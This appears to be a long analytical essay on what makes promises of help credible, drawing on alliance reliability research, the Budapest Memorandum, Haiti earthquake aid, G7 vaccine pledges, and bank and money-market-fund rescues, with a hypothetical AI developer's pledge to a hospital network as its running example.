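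The thresholds also suggest why such deals would be hard to make in a race between AI developers. Suppose each promises to delay a risky model if the other does. C is then what a developer loses by waiting, and K must be larger. If the first company to release the model could take most of the market, the compensation would have to exceed the value of that lead, and few companies could put up so much in advance.

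### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest consider a promise with even higher stakes. If other governments feared that AI would give the United States an advantage overwhelming enough to threaten their survival, they might attack first to prevent it. The United States could lower that risk by promising restraint, but it would have to convince them that it would keep the promise once it had the power to break it.

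Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. First, a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and that no longer needs other states' good opinion. Second, the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Patell and Guest suggest that rivals would be especially inclined to expect such a change, because nobody in government has ever held so much power.

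Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals here. In the advertising example, spending worked as a signal because the trustworthy developer had more to gain from being believed. Here an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one, because avoiding an early attack gives it the chance to dominate everyone later, so it will match any amount a restrained state would spend. Patell and Guest think reducible costs such as escrow are more likely to work, though only if the sum at stake can keep pace with the gains from breaking the promise. They suggest, among other things, increasing the deposit as the economy grows.

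A stronger measure is a "foreclosure guarantee", a step that makes breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when an operator asks. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need to be sure that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even a safe system might help build an unsafe successor or invent a weapon that works without the system.

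For the near term, they propose combining more modest measures, including regular diplomacy, stronger congressional control over first strikes, and respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave. They accept that these would probably not satisfy a rival that was certain both that America would become dominant and that it had bad intentions. Real governments would be less certain, and some added reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking. Similarly, the hospital network doesn't need to be certain of help, since it can drop its backup once the chance of help reaches one half.

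To make a promise of help credible, the promisor has to give up its ability to withhold the help, which is the opposite of foreclosure, where it gives up its ability to act. For example, the developer could give the network's repair team a key that opens access to its model as soon as the outside party declares a crisis, with no further approval. The helping condition would then no longer matter for model access, because the developer would have no decision to make. The developer would have to renew the arrangement for every new model, and the arrangement could not cover help from engineers, who can always choose not to come.

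### Why promisors stay vague

Most promisors do not use these devices, and many avoid even naming a trigger or an amount. According to Snyder and Borghard, the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a new commitment in the twentieth-century crises they studied. Leaders left the time, place and nature of their response open because they wanted to learn more about the other side first. Fearon suggests another reason for avoiding firm threats, that an ally may treat one as unconditional support and provoke a fight.

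Economists call this last problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Suppose the network could pay 0.5 a year to keep its software up to date, which would cut the yearly risk of an ordinary crisis from 0.2 to 0.1. If the network were sure of a full rescue, it would gain nothing by updating, and the developer would spend an average of 2 a year on rescues instead of 1.

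A vague pledge can restore the incentive to update. If the network puts the chance of help at p, updating its software saves it 2(1 − p) a year, which justifies the expense as long as p is at most 0.75. If p is 0.6, the network would update and still rely on the pledge, at a total cost of 1.3 a year compared with 2 for the backup. Central banks have long used the phrase "constructive ambiguity" for leaving troubled banks unsure whether they will be rescued.

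But the developer can do better by clearly promising to help in every crisis and charging the network 6 for each rescue. Updating then saves the network 0.6 a year, so the network still updates, and its total cost falls to 1.1. The developer's average cost falls from 0.6 a year under the vague pledge to 0.4. Both are better off because no crisis goes without help. The charge also cuts the developer's net cost of an ordinary rescue to 4, which its stake alone covers.

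Vagueness is even less useful against what the economist James Buchanan named the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. Someone who cares enough to help whatever happens cannot get the other party to take precautions by threatening to withhold help. If a hospital group paid the developer fees of 12, the developer would rescue it from any ordinary attack, and the group could work this out however vague the developer's statements were. The developer would have to agree on a charge, or require precautions, before a crisis began.

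A better reason for caution is that some rescues cost more than they save. If a severe attack would cost the network 30, as assumed earlier, a rescue costing 40 would save the network 30 and the developer 4 in fees, leaving the two together 6 worse off. An escape clause could let the developer pay the network 30 instead. With the lost fees, that would cost the developer 34, so it would pay rather than spend 40 on a rescue. If it had already spent 12 on preparations, though, a rescue would cost only 28 more, and it would send its engineers. Without a court to enforce it, the clause would need to be backed by a deposit of 30. A hospital might also reasonably refuse such a clause, since money does not treat the patients it has to turn away.

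An escape clause is dangerous if the promisor decides when it applies. Snyder and Borghard cite survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which "audience costs shrink dramatically" when a president could explain a retreat by pointing to new information. A developer can nearly always find new information in a crisis. The outside party that declares the crisis should therefore also decide whether the developer may use the clause.

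### When a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

A promisor may take on a legal penalty without meaning to. American courts sometimes enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, so a hospital that cancelled its backup after reading a pledge could try to sue. It would have to persuade the court that the promise was clear and that relying on it was reasonable, which would be difficult if the pledge disclaimed any legal obligation. Even if the hospital won, it might recover only what it had lost by relying on the pledge. English courts generally accept this kind of reliance as a defence but not as grounds for suing.

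Laws against deception can also penalize a broken promise, without the hospital having to sue. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and has brought many cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises. A broken promise is not always deceptive, but the agency's case is stronger if the company never meant to keep its word or if it misstated present facts, for example by claiming to have engineers on call when it had none. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 30 would add 3 to T.

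Governments can bind themselves by public statements too. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though no other state had given anything in return. The court relied on France's apparent intention to be bound, so a government that wants to avoid a legal obligation can word its statement less firmly.

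Legal risk also gives a company's lawyers good reason to strike the trigger, the amount and the deadline from a pledge, but without those details hospitals cannot tell whether the developer has kept its word.

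## How often states have helped their allies in war

Alliances provide the longest record of what promisors do when helping turns out to be a heavy burden. Most alliances rest on treaties, which international law treats as binding, but no court can send one country's army to defend another. A government whose ally is attacked therefore faces the same helping condition as the developer, with the cost of war as C.

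An alliance treaty is a stronger commitment than a company's pledge. Governments negotiate the terms, legislatures often have to approve them, and allied armies may train together for years, all of which makes refusing harder or helping easier. Allies may also expect help in return, which a hospital can't offer a software company. But a government that keeps its word may lose thousands of soldiers. Wars also have attackers, who can consider before they start whether anyone will defend the victim.

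### From a quarter to three-quarters

The first statistical counts of how often states honoured their alliances appeared in 1980. Alan Sabrosky put the figure at 27 per cent of cases, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King put it at 23 per cent, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Both counts measured whether states had joined their allies' wars, but many alliances oblige their members only to consult each other, to stay neutral or not to attack each other.

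In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) compared what states did with what they had promised. For each war, they identified the fighting states' alliances and checked whether the event that triggers the promise had occurred. Storm gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, in which the United States had limited its duty of defence to communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to act when India attacked Pakistan in 1971. After excluding such cases, Leeds and her colleagues found that states had kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

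That figure also counts states that kept a promise to stay neutral, which is much easier than joining a war, so it is not the chance that help arrives.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found that states had kept only 50 per cent of their promises. For defence pacts, the kind closest to a pledge of help, Storm reports a rate of 41 per cent. The percentages and totals in Storm's review are consistent with 36 of 59 promises kept before 1945 (61 per cent) and 6 of 43 from 1945 onwards (14 per cent). In the newest count, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) use updated data covering two hundred years and find that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that a war had triggered, though a smaller share after 1945.

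| Count | Period | What it measures | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Joining an ally's war | 23% |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Joining an ally's war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Doing what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all pacts | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | Fighting for an ally under attack | 41% |
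| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Fulfilling an alliance that a war had triggered | About 67% |

A recipient could justify either relying on a pledge or keeping its own backup, depending on which of these figures it chooses. If the chance of help is two-thirds, relying on the pledge would cost the hospital network an average of 1.3 a year, less than the 2 it pays for its backup. If the chance is 14 per cent, the figure for defence pacts since 1945, relying on the pledge would cost an average of 3.4 a year, more than the backup.

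### Why the counts disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann treat a state as taking part in a war if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. Storm objects that this leaves out weapons, military bases, political support and limited uses of force, any of which might end a crisis.

The rule matters a great deal for the United States, which on this data has kept no defence promise since 1945. Storm traces that result to five cases. One is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when Communist China shelled islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The American navy escorted supply ships towards the islands, and the Nationalists kept control of the islands, but the case counts as a broken promise because American forces did not join the fighting.

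Two more of the five come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries through treaties covering the Americas. It could not have kept both promises, because fighting for one country would have meant fighting against the other. Removing these two cases would matter more than in a sample of hundreds, because there are only 43 defence cases since 1945.

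The success rate also depends on whether researchers count alliances or individual allies. Suppose four alliances of two members each face a war, and in all four the ally helps. In a fifth alliance, one of the ten members is attacked and three of the other nine help. If researchers count alliances, and treat the fifth as broken because most members stayed away, the success rate is four out of five, or 80 per cent. If they count allies, it is seven out of thirteen, or 54 per cent. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds make estimates at both levels. They trace the low rate for large alliances after 1945 to a small number of closely related cases, so it is risky to conclude that governments in general have become less faithful.

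Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data cover only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths in a year, and such wars have also become rarer. Of the 265 defence alliances recorded between 1816 and 2003, states formed 161 in 1945 or later, yet wars of this kind tested alliances fewer times in that period than before it. According to Storm, they tested 53 per cent of the alliances active before 1945 and only 19 per cent of those active from 1945 onwards.

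### Attackers choose which promises to test

Wars tend to break out where an ally's promise looks doubtful, because a state that expects its target's ally to fight has a good reason not to attack. The alliances that face a war are therefore not a random sample of all alliances.

Suppose a hundred countries each have one ally. Eighty of the allies are firm and would help in 90 per cent of wars, and twenty are doubtful and would help in 30 per cent. If attackers chose their victims at random, allies would help in 78 per cent of wars. Suppose instead that they attack one in twenty of the countries with firm allies and two in five of the countries with doubtful ones. Firm allies would then help in an average of 3.6 out of four wars, and doubtful allies in 2.4 out of eight. A historian would find that allies had kept their promises in only six of the twelve wars, or half.

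Attackers do seem to choose in this way. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) summarises a study of military disputes from 1816 to 2000. States in alliances with a high level of peacetime military coordination were 23 per cent less likely to become targets than states in alliances with little. A weak ally deterred attackers better if it shared the state's outlook on foreign policy, and an ally with a different outlook had to be stronger. Coordination may not explain all of this difference, since states may coordinate most closely with allies they already trust.

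A second kind of selection works in the opposite direction. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* finds that alliances that look less reliable because a member has become much stronger or weaker are especially likely to be the target of a dispute, but that their disputes are the least likely to escalate. One plausible reason is that a country that doubts its ally gives in. If so, some of the least reliable promises are missing from counts of how often states helped their allies in war, because the threatened country made concessions and avoided war.

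In the example, if four of the eight countries with doubtful allies gave in without fighting, there would be eight wars, and allies would help in 60 per cent of them. If seven gave in, there would be five wars, and allies would help in 78 per cent, which happens to be the true figure. The historical counts probably still make allies look less reliable than they are, but nobody knows by how much.

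Storm would go further and count an alliance as reliable if it deters attack. Deterrence shows that potential attackers believed the promise, or at least did not want to test it. The ally might still have refused to help if war had come, and nobody can tell an untested bluff from a sincere promise. The country may also have been safe because it was strong, or because nobody wanted to attack it.

This problem arises only in crises that somebody starts on purpose. Having a mutual aid partner doesn't change a utility's chance of being hit by a storm, so the record of mutual aid after storms doesn't have this problem. The hospital network's position is closer to a state's, because a criminal gang seeking a ransom might prefer to attack a hospital that it expects nobody to help.

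### Which promises states break

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds examined why states break their alliance promises. She reasoned that governments seldom take on the burdens of a treaty they already expect to break. She therefore expected most violations to come from states whose circumstances had changed since signing, or that lost little by breaking their word. Her data for 1816 to 1944 supported this. States were more likely to break their promises if their military power or political institutions had changed since the alliance began. Major powers broke their promises more often than minor ones, and democracies did so less often than other states.

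A promise can become less reliable if the state that made it grows either stronger or weaker. A much stronger state may no longer need its ally and so have less reason to help, while a weaker one may find war too damaging. The developer might likewise outgrow the hospital market and lose interest in the network's fees, or shrink until it could not spare the engineers. Either change would be a reason for the network to reconsider its backup, even if the pledge on the developer's website had not changed.

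Leeds's finding about institutions is compatible with the evidence that a state's reputation outlasts the leader who earned it. A new constitution or a revolution changes who has to approve a war and whose interests count, whereas an ordinary change of leader may not.

The finding about democracies is more controversial. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, an article for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues that geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to renege, not domestic institutions, explain how reliable allies are. A democracy whose allies rarely need help that requires sacrifice would have a good record even if its voters didn't mind broken promises.

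Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking a commitment, so they design agreements they will probably be able to keep, which may lead them to prefer limited or flexible terms. If so, a good record of compliance partly reflects modest promises. The counts also don't show how often a treaty changed a government's decision, since some governments would have fought for their neighbour without one.

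### What Article 5 requires

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the best-known promise of military help, lets each NATO member choose what help to give. The members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all, and each must then assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes, which in the United States leaves a role for Congress.

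NATO's Article 5 lets each government judge for itself what help is necessary. A member that sent only medical supplies to an invaded ally could claim to have complied, though the other members would be unlikely to accept the claim. The American states' mutual aid compact is stricter on this point, even though it has an exception for a state's own protection.

This discretion is typical of American treaties. Storm notes that almost all two-party US defence treaties require the parties only to act to meet the common danger in accordance with their constitutional processes, and set no deadline or scale of help. President Eisenhower, whose administration concluded more than a third of the country's post-war defence alliances, was particularly careful to avoid overly restrictive commitments.

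NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies' help included radar aircraft to patrol American airspace. Counts of alliance reliability exclude the event because the attackers were not a state. No war that meets their criteria has tested NATO, so the counts include neither a success nor a failure for the alliance.

The wording of Article 5 can't explain why governments have taken it so seriously for so long. Much of its credibility comes from things outside the text, such as a joint command and American troops stationed in Europe. An attack that killed those troops would immediately give the United States a large stake in responding, however it interpreted the treaty.

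### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum on "security assurances" with it in Budapest on 5 December 1994.

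Most of the memorandum concerns restraint. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows, and not to coerce it economically. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear power.

The promise of help is much smaller. The three powers promised to seek immediate UN Security Council action to assist Ukraine if it suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". It is unclear whether the quoted words apply to both aggression and threats or only to threats. All four signatories also agreed to consult if a question arose about the commitments. None of them promised to send weapons or troops.

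Russia seized Crimea in 2014. That March, Ukraine asked for the promised consultations, and American and British ministers met its foreign minister in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister did not take part. In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine and vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning it. The drafters had made help depend on the Security Council, where Russia, one of the states that made the pledge, could block any decision.

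The signatories dispute what they promised. Russian officials have argued that the memorandum obliged their country only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with its clauses on borders and the use of force. President Putin also suggested in 2014 that the change of government in Kyiv had created a new state, to which Russia had made no promise. Many Ukrainians understood the document as a guarantee of protection. American negotiators avoided the English word "guarantee" because they associated it with the military commitment to NATO allies, but the Ukrainian and Russian versions use a word that means "guarantee".

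The memorandum's legal status is also in dispute. American officials have described its assurances as political commitments, and the Senate never voted on it as a treaty. Ukraine registered it as a treaty with the United Nations in 2014, and some lawyers agree that it is binding, citing its formal wording and the fact that it took effect on signature. As in the French nuclear testing case, its legal force depends largely on whether the governments intended to bind themselves.

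Settling whether the Budapest Memorandum was legally binding would probably not have protected Ukraine. Russia was already bound by the United Nations Charter, which forbids the use of force against another state's territory, and it invaded anyway. Even a binding text would not have obliged Britain or the United States to fight, because neither had promised to. Both imposed sanctions and supplied Ukraine with large quantities of weapons, which went far beyond what the memorandum required. Their own interest in stopping Russia explains this better than the assurances do. A study that counts only troops sent into battle as help would record none from either country.

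### Why governments choose treaties or informal promises

In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson explains why governments often prefer informal agreements to treaties. A government can reach an informal agreement quickly, keep it out of public view, avoid a vote in the legislature and revise it easily when circumstances change. But an informal promise is usually less convincing because a treaty puts a government's reputation at stake more openly.

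A government may be willing to make only an informal promise. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, but refused to put the offer in a signed letter. The missiles were gone by the following spring. Few outsiders knew of the promise and could have punished the United States for breaking it, but the Soviet leadership could have made it public.

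James Morrow argues in *Alliances: Why Write Them Down?* (2000) that two states with an obvious shared interest in each other's survival would fight together without a treaty. A written commitment is useful when outsiders might doubt that interest. It specifies what the allies will do and for whom, and it can be more believable because it requires peacetime effort, such as joint planning, and because breaking a public promise is embarrassing.

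The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* describes Israel and Taiwan as quasi-allies of the United States, with ambiguous but closely entangled defence ties and no formal American commitment to defend them. The lack of a treaty is therefore a poor guide to whether the United States would help. Israel and Taiwan have to judge that from American interests and preparations, while Washington remains free to decide case by case.

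## Promised money, supplies and bank support in emergencies

Aid pledges differ from promises of military help because an attacker can choose a victim whose allies look unreliable, while an earthquake strikes regardless of how reliable a country's donors look. Aid pledges also tend to name a sum of money or a number of doses, so outsiders can compare what donors promised with what they delivered. Banks and fund managers, by contrast, have often rescued investors they had never formally promised to help.

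### Aid to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake

On 31 March 2010, less than three months after an earthquake devastated Haiti, 58 donors met in New York and pledged aid for its recovery. According to the UN Office of the Special Envoy for Haiti's *International Assistance to Haiti*, 55 of them were governments or multilateral institutions. The office regularly counted what those 55 had paid. The table combines four of its counts, from PBS's *Haiti Reconstruction Aid Falls Short, New Figures Show* (2011), the think tank CEPR's *Donor Aid Disbursements Increase 0.6 Percentage Points in 2.5 Months* (2011), the office's own *Analysis shows 52.9 percent disbursement rate for Haiti recovery* (2012) and a later update from CEPR (2012).

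| Date of count | Years the pledges covered | Pledged | Paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 | 2010 | $2.01 billion | $1.28 billion | 63.6% |
| June 2011 | 2010–2011 | $4.6 billion | $1.74 billion | 37.8% |
| January 2012 | 2010–2011 | $4.50 billion | About $2.38 billion | 52.9% |
| April 2012 | 2010–2012 | $5.48 billion | $2.48 billion | 45.3% |

The share fell between January and April 2012, even though donors paid another $96 million, because the April count added money promised for a year that had eight months left. The June 2011 count also included money promised for a period that had not ended. The first and third rows are fairer to the donors because the period of the pledges had ended. After two years, donors had paid just over half of what they had promised for that period.

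Donors paid about $1.1 billion in 2011, and part of that was presumably money they had promised for 2010. A later UN count, reported by Caribbean Journal, put total payments at $2.79 billion, or about half of the $5.48 billion. Without a firm deadline, such a count can't distinguish a donor that will pay next year from one that will never pay, and conference pledges "for recovery" seldom have one.

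Many donors said they were waiting for Haiti's new government to take office. CEPR was sceptical, because the share of pledged money paid rose only from 37.2 to 37.8 per cent between March and June 2011, and the United States had paid just $120 million of more than $900 million. But the new president had taken office only in May, so the June figures were an early test of the donors' explanation.

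Even money that donors had paid did not always reach the Haitian government. By April 2012, two-thirds of it had gone as grants to multilateral agencies, charities and private contractors. Only 7 per cent of what individual governments had paid went into Haiti's budget, according to HaitiLibre's *Between pledges and disbursements* (2012). Donors could therefore keep their pledges while a ministry that had planned to rebuild schools with the money received none of it.

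Loans also make pledge totals harder to interpret. In January 2023, donors meeting in Geneva pledged more than $9 billion to help Pakistan recover from the previous year's floods. Pakistan's finance minister, Ishaq Dar, said soon afterwards that about 90 per cent of this was loans for particular projects, spread over three years. By that estimate, a recipient that counted the whole pledge as cash grants would have expected roughly ten times too much grant money.

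The Haitian figures show how much money arrived but are weak evidence about why. A donor may fall behind because its legislature has not approved the money, because the recipient has no project ready, or because attention has shifted to other matters. No one knows what the same donors would have given without a conference, so the payments can't be attributed to the pledges.

### The G7's vaccine doses

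At their June 2021 summit in Carbis Bay, Cornwall, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, promised "to share at least 870 million doses" of COVID-19 vaccine "directly over the next year". The wording comes from the G7 Research Group's *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2022). They aimed to deliver at least half the doses by the end of 2021, according to *G7 announces pledges of 870 million COVID-19 vaccine doses* (2021) by Gavi, an international vaccine alliance that helped to run COVAX, a scheme for supplying poorer countries.

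Larger totals circulated at the same time. Gavi also counted one billion doses by including pledges made since February. The White House's *United States and G7 Partners Will Provide More Than 2 Billion Vaccines* (2021) reported 2.3 billion by counting from 2020, which added more than a billion doses that the same governments had already promised to share or finance. It also included support for building new production capacity.

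Some governments also relabelled old money. The United States pledged 500 million doses, but Gulf News' *G-7's 1 billion pledge for new vaccine doses comes up short* reported that it would pay for them partly with $2 billion it had already promised to COVAX. Canada described its contribution as up to 100 million doses, of which it would donate 13 million directly. The rest came from counting C$440 million it had announced earlier. A health ministry that added the old and new announcements together would have counted the same money twice. Relabelling breaks no promise, though, and buying doses directly may even have been a better use of the American money.

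By the end of 2021 the pledge appeared to be ahead of schedule. A British minister told Parliament, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that G7 members had reported donating 770 million doses. But not all donated doses had been delivered. Another answer on the site said that Britain had met its own goal of 30 million, although only 23.3 million had reached the countries that needed them. COVAX held another 7.5 million that it had not yet allocated or shipped.

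In March 2022 the G7 Research Group gave the members an average score of 88 per cent on this pledge. The score reflects ratings of compliance, not the share of doses delivered. The group rated each member 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. Six members scored 1, while Britain and Italy scored 0. The average was 0.75, which is 88 per cent when the scale from −1 to 1 is converted to 0 to 100 per cent.

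The People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, counted doses that had arrived. The table gives its figures for 9 June 2022. The figure for "Team Europe" (the European Union and its members) uses the 56 per cent delivery rate that The Independent reported. The pledges include those that governments made after the summit.

| Promisor | Pledged (millions) | Delivered (millions) | Share |
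|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,200 | 551 | 46% |
| Team Europe | 700 | About 395 | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 100 | 39 | 39% |
| Japan | 60 | 38 | 64% |
| Canada | 51 | 15 | 30% |

Together these promisors had delivered about 1.04 billion doses, slightly less than half of the 2.1 billion they had promised by then but more than the 870 million in the original pledge. The comparison slightly overstates the G7's performance, because Team Europe includes countries outside the group and some of the doses may have arrived before the summit. Still, the G7 as a whole came close to keeping its Carbis Bay pledge, largely because of the United States. Britain, which had hosted the summit, was far behind, with three weeks left to deliver 61 million of the 100 million doses it had promised to deliver by June 2022. Canada had delivered a smaller share of its pledge, but its deadline was the end of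 the year.

Donors can also deliver doses by the pledged date but too late to help patients. The Independent quoted a critic complaining that rich countries passed on doses they no longer needed, after millions had died. Delay would matter in much the same way to the hospital network. Suppose the 20 that it loses in an ordinary attack builds up evenly over ten days. Engineers who arrive after six days can save it at most 8, but sending them still costs the developer 10, and the developer could truthfully report that it had kept its pledge.

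Cost probably explains much of the timing. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, promised "surplus" doses, according to The Kathmandu Post's *What are G7 countries pledging on vaccine doses* (2021), and a country gives up little by donating a surplus. On this explanation, governments kept their pledges once they had vaccinated their own people and C had fallen. But factories were also producing far more vaccine by then, and by 2022 supply exceeded demand in many poorer countries. The delivery figures alone don't establish whether donors were unwilling, or whether vaccine was scarce at first and demand was low later.

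### How a bank rescues investors it owes nothing

A bank that has lent $100 million on credit cards can sell those debts to a trust, a legally separate body that raises the money from investors. Cardholders' repayments then go to the investors, who also bear any losses from defaults beyond whatever cushion the deal provides. This is called securitisation, and the bank is the deal's sponsor. The sponsor no longer needs to hold capital against the debts. At the 8 per cent then required of American banks, that capital would be $8 million.

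The bank keeps this advantage only if it has truly sold the debts. A written promise to cover the investors' losses would put the debts back on its books, so banks avoid making one. When a bank covers the losses anyway, economists call this implicit recourse.

Higgins and Mason (2003), in *What Is the Value of Recourse to Asset Backed Securities*, searched news reports from 1987 to 2001 and found 17 such rescues, by 10 banks. The rescues supported 92 securities issues worth about $35.5 billion, far more than the banks spent to protect them. Some moved better-quality accounts into the struggling trust or sold it new card debts at a discount. Others enlarged the cushion that absorbs losses before investors do, and one gave up its fee for collecting the payments.

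Only two card deals in the period went wrong without a rescue, and the sponsors of both, Republic Bank of Delaware and Southeast Bank, failed. Investors in those deals still got all their principal back. If each rescue and each failure counts as one case, sponsors helped in 17 of 19 cases.

Most of these banks stood to lose a lot themselves if their trusts' card debts performed badly. A card trust uses cardholders' repayments to buy new card debts from the bank. If the debts perform badly enough, the trust must stop buying and repay its investors early, and the bank then has to finance all its customers' new borrowing itself. AT&T's card bank managed card loans worth 265 times the assets on its own books, so it could hardly have survived doing so. In the helping condition, S includes this danger.

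American bank regulators wrote in 2002 that banks typically gave this support because they feared losing access to the market for such securities. After giving support, the banks that Higgins and Mason studied sold new securities on much the same terms as before, but they waited more than four times as long as usual to do so. Comparable banks that had given no such support waited 2.3 times as long as usual over the same periods, or about 1.5 times without one extreme case. Investors may have been reacting to the bad loans rather than to the rescue, and nobody can observe how long the same banks would have had to wait if they had refused to help.

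Shareholders did not seem to mind the rescues. In the two days around the news of a rescue, the sponsor's shares rose by an average of 1 per cent more than the market's movement would predict, and shares in other card banks by 0.66 per cent more. Higgins and Mason suggest that investors took a rescue as a sign that the trouble was temporary.

They also tested whether weak banks were the ones giving support. The rescuers had higher and steadier profits and more cash than other card banks, though they were smaller. This fits the idea that a sponsor helps when it can afford to. But most of the other banks had no failing trust to rescue, so the comparison doesn't separate banks that were unwilling to help from banks that had no need to.

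*Special Purpose Vehicles and Securitization*, by the economists Gary Gorton and Nicholas Souleles, shows that an unwritten understanding of this kind can be self-enforcing when a bank returns to the market repeatedly. If investors count on the sponsor's help, they should care about its financial health, even though the trust is legally separate. Gorton and Souleles found that investors did demand higher interest on card securities when the sponsor had a lower credit rating. This is good evidence that investors expected help, though a weak sponsor may also choose worse borrowers or collect debts less well.

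The regulators disliked the practice because a bank that will rescue its trusts whatever the contract says has kept the risk while holding no capital against it. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, threatened in 1996 to put rescued debts back on banks' books, but none of the 17 rescues led to that. Calomiris and Mason (2003), in *Credit Card Securitization and Regulatory Arbitrage*, thought the worry was exaggerated, because banks that securitised card debts set their capital according to how risky the market thought they were, and did not seem to be exploiting the government's safety net.

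### Investment vehicles in 2007 and 2008

Structured investment vehicles were a riskier version of the same idea. They borrowed for a few weeks or months at a time and bought debts that took years to repay, including mortgage securities. In August 2007 lenders became frightened of mortgages and stopped renewing the vehicles' loans, so the vehicles faced having to sell all their assets at once.

Some sponsors carried out rescues far larger than any card rescue. In November 2007 HSBC said it would take on two vehicles with $45 billion of assets, and in December Citigroup took on seven with $49 billion. Vehicles run by small independent managers had nobody to take them on, and several collapsed. Standard Chartered offered to support its vehicle, Whistlejacket, but withdrew the offer in February 2008 after falling prices had pushed the vehicle into receivership. A handful of prominent cases can't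 establish a rule, but Standard Chartered was solvent and had a reputation to protect, so reputation was evidently not always enough to secure a rescue.

### Money market funds

Many of the vehicles' lenders were money market funds, which invest their investors' cash in short-term loans and let them withdraw at any time for $1 a share. A fund may round its share price to the nearest cent, so a loss of more than half a per cent usually takes the price below $1, which managers call "breaking the buck". Investors legally bear the loss, but the fund's sponsor (the management company and its parent) can cover it by giving the fund cash or by buying its bad loans for more than they are worth.

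Sponsors had supported their money market funds for decades. McCabe (2010) reports in *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises* that 25 sponsors intervened in 1994, when a jump in interest rates caused losses. At least 44 funds received support in the crisis that began in August 2007, and almost 20 per cent of all money market funds received it in September and October 2008.

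Brady, Anadu and Cooper (2012), in *The Stability of Prime Money Market Mutual Funds*, read the audited accounts of 341 American funds that lent to private borrowers. Between 2007 and 2011, sponsors gave 78 of these funds direct support totalling at least $4.4 billion. For 21 funds, support in a single year exceeded half a per cent of assets, so they would almost certainly have broken the buck without it. Adding up repeated support to the same fund raises the number to 31. The largest rescue relative to a fund's size was Russell's, at 6.3 per cent of assets.

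One fund broke the buck in those years. If the cautious figure of 21 is right, sponsors saved 21 of the 22 funds that needed help.

The total cost is less certain. The credit-rating agency Moody's counted at least $12.1 billion spent by at least 20 managers in the United States and Europe, according to Crane Data, a publisher that covers the industry. Brady and colleagues covered only American funds and left out both guarantees that no fund had called on and purchases where the sponsor reported no loss, such as the $5.69 billion of securities that Credit Suisse bought from one of its funds in 2007. *‘Sponsor Support’ for Money Market Funds Is Old—and Overblown—News*, a reply to such counts from the funds' trade association, ICI, argues that support in 2010 and 2011 nearly always removed very small losses left over from the crisis. Brady and colleagues agree that many of the later payments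 were small, which is why the 21 rescues are more informative than the 78.

### The fund that nobody saved

The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of debt issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers, about 1.2 per cent of the fund's assets, when Lehman went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The fund's management company had an unusually strong reason to protect its name, because its founders had created the first money market fund. According to a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which McCabe cites, the managers assured investors, the press and rating agencies that day that the company would protect the fund's $1 share price. The company never provided that support, and the next afternoon the fund announced that its share price had fallen below $1. A jury later cleared one of the founders and his son of fraud.

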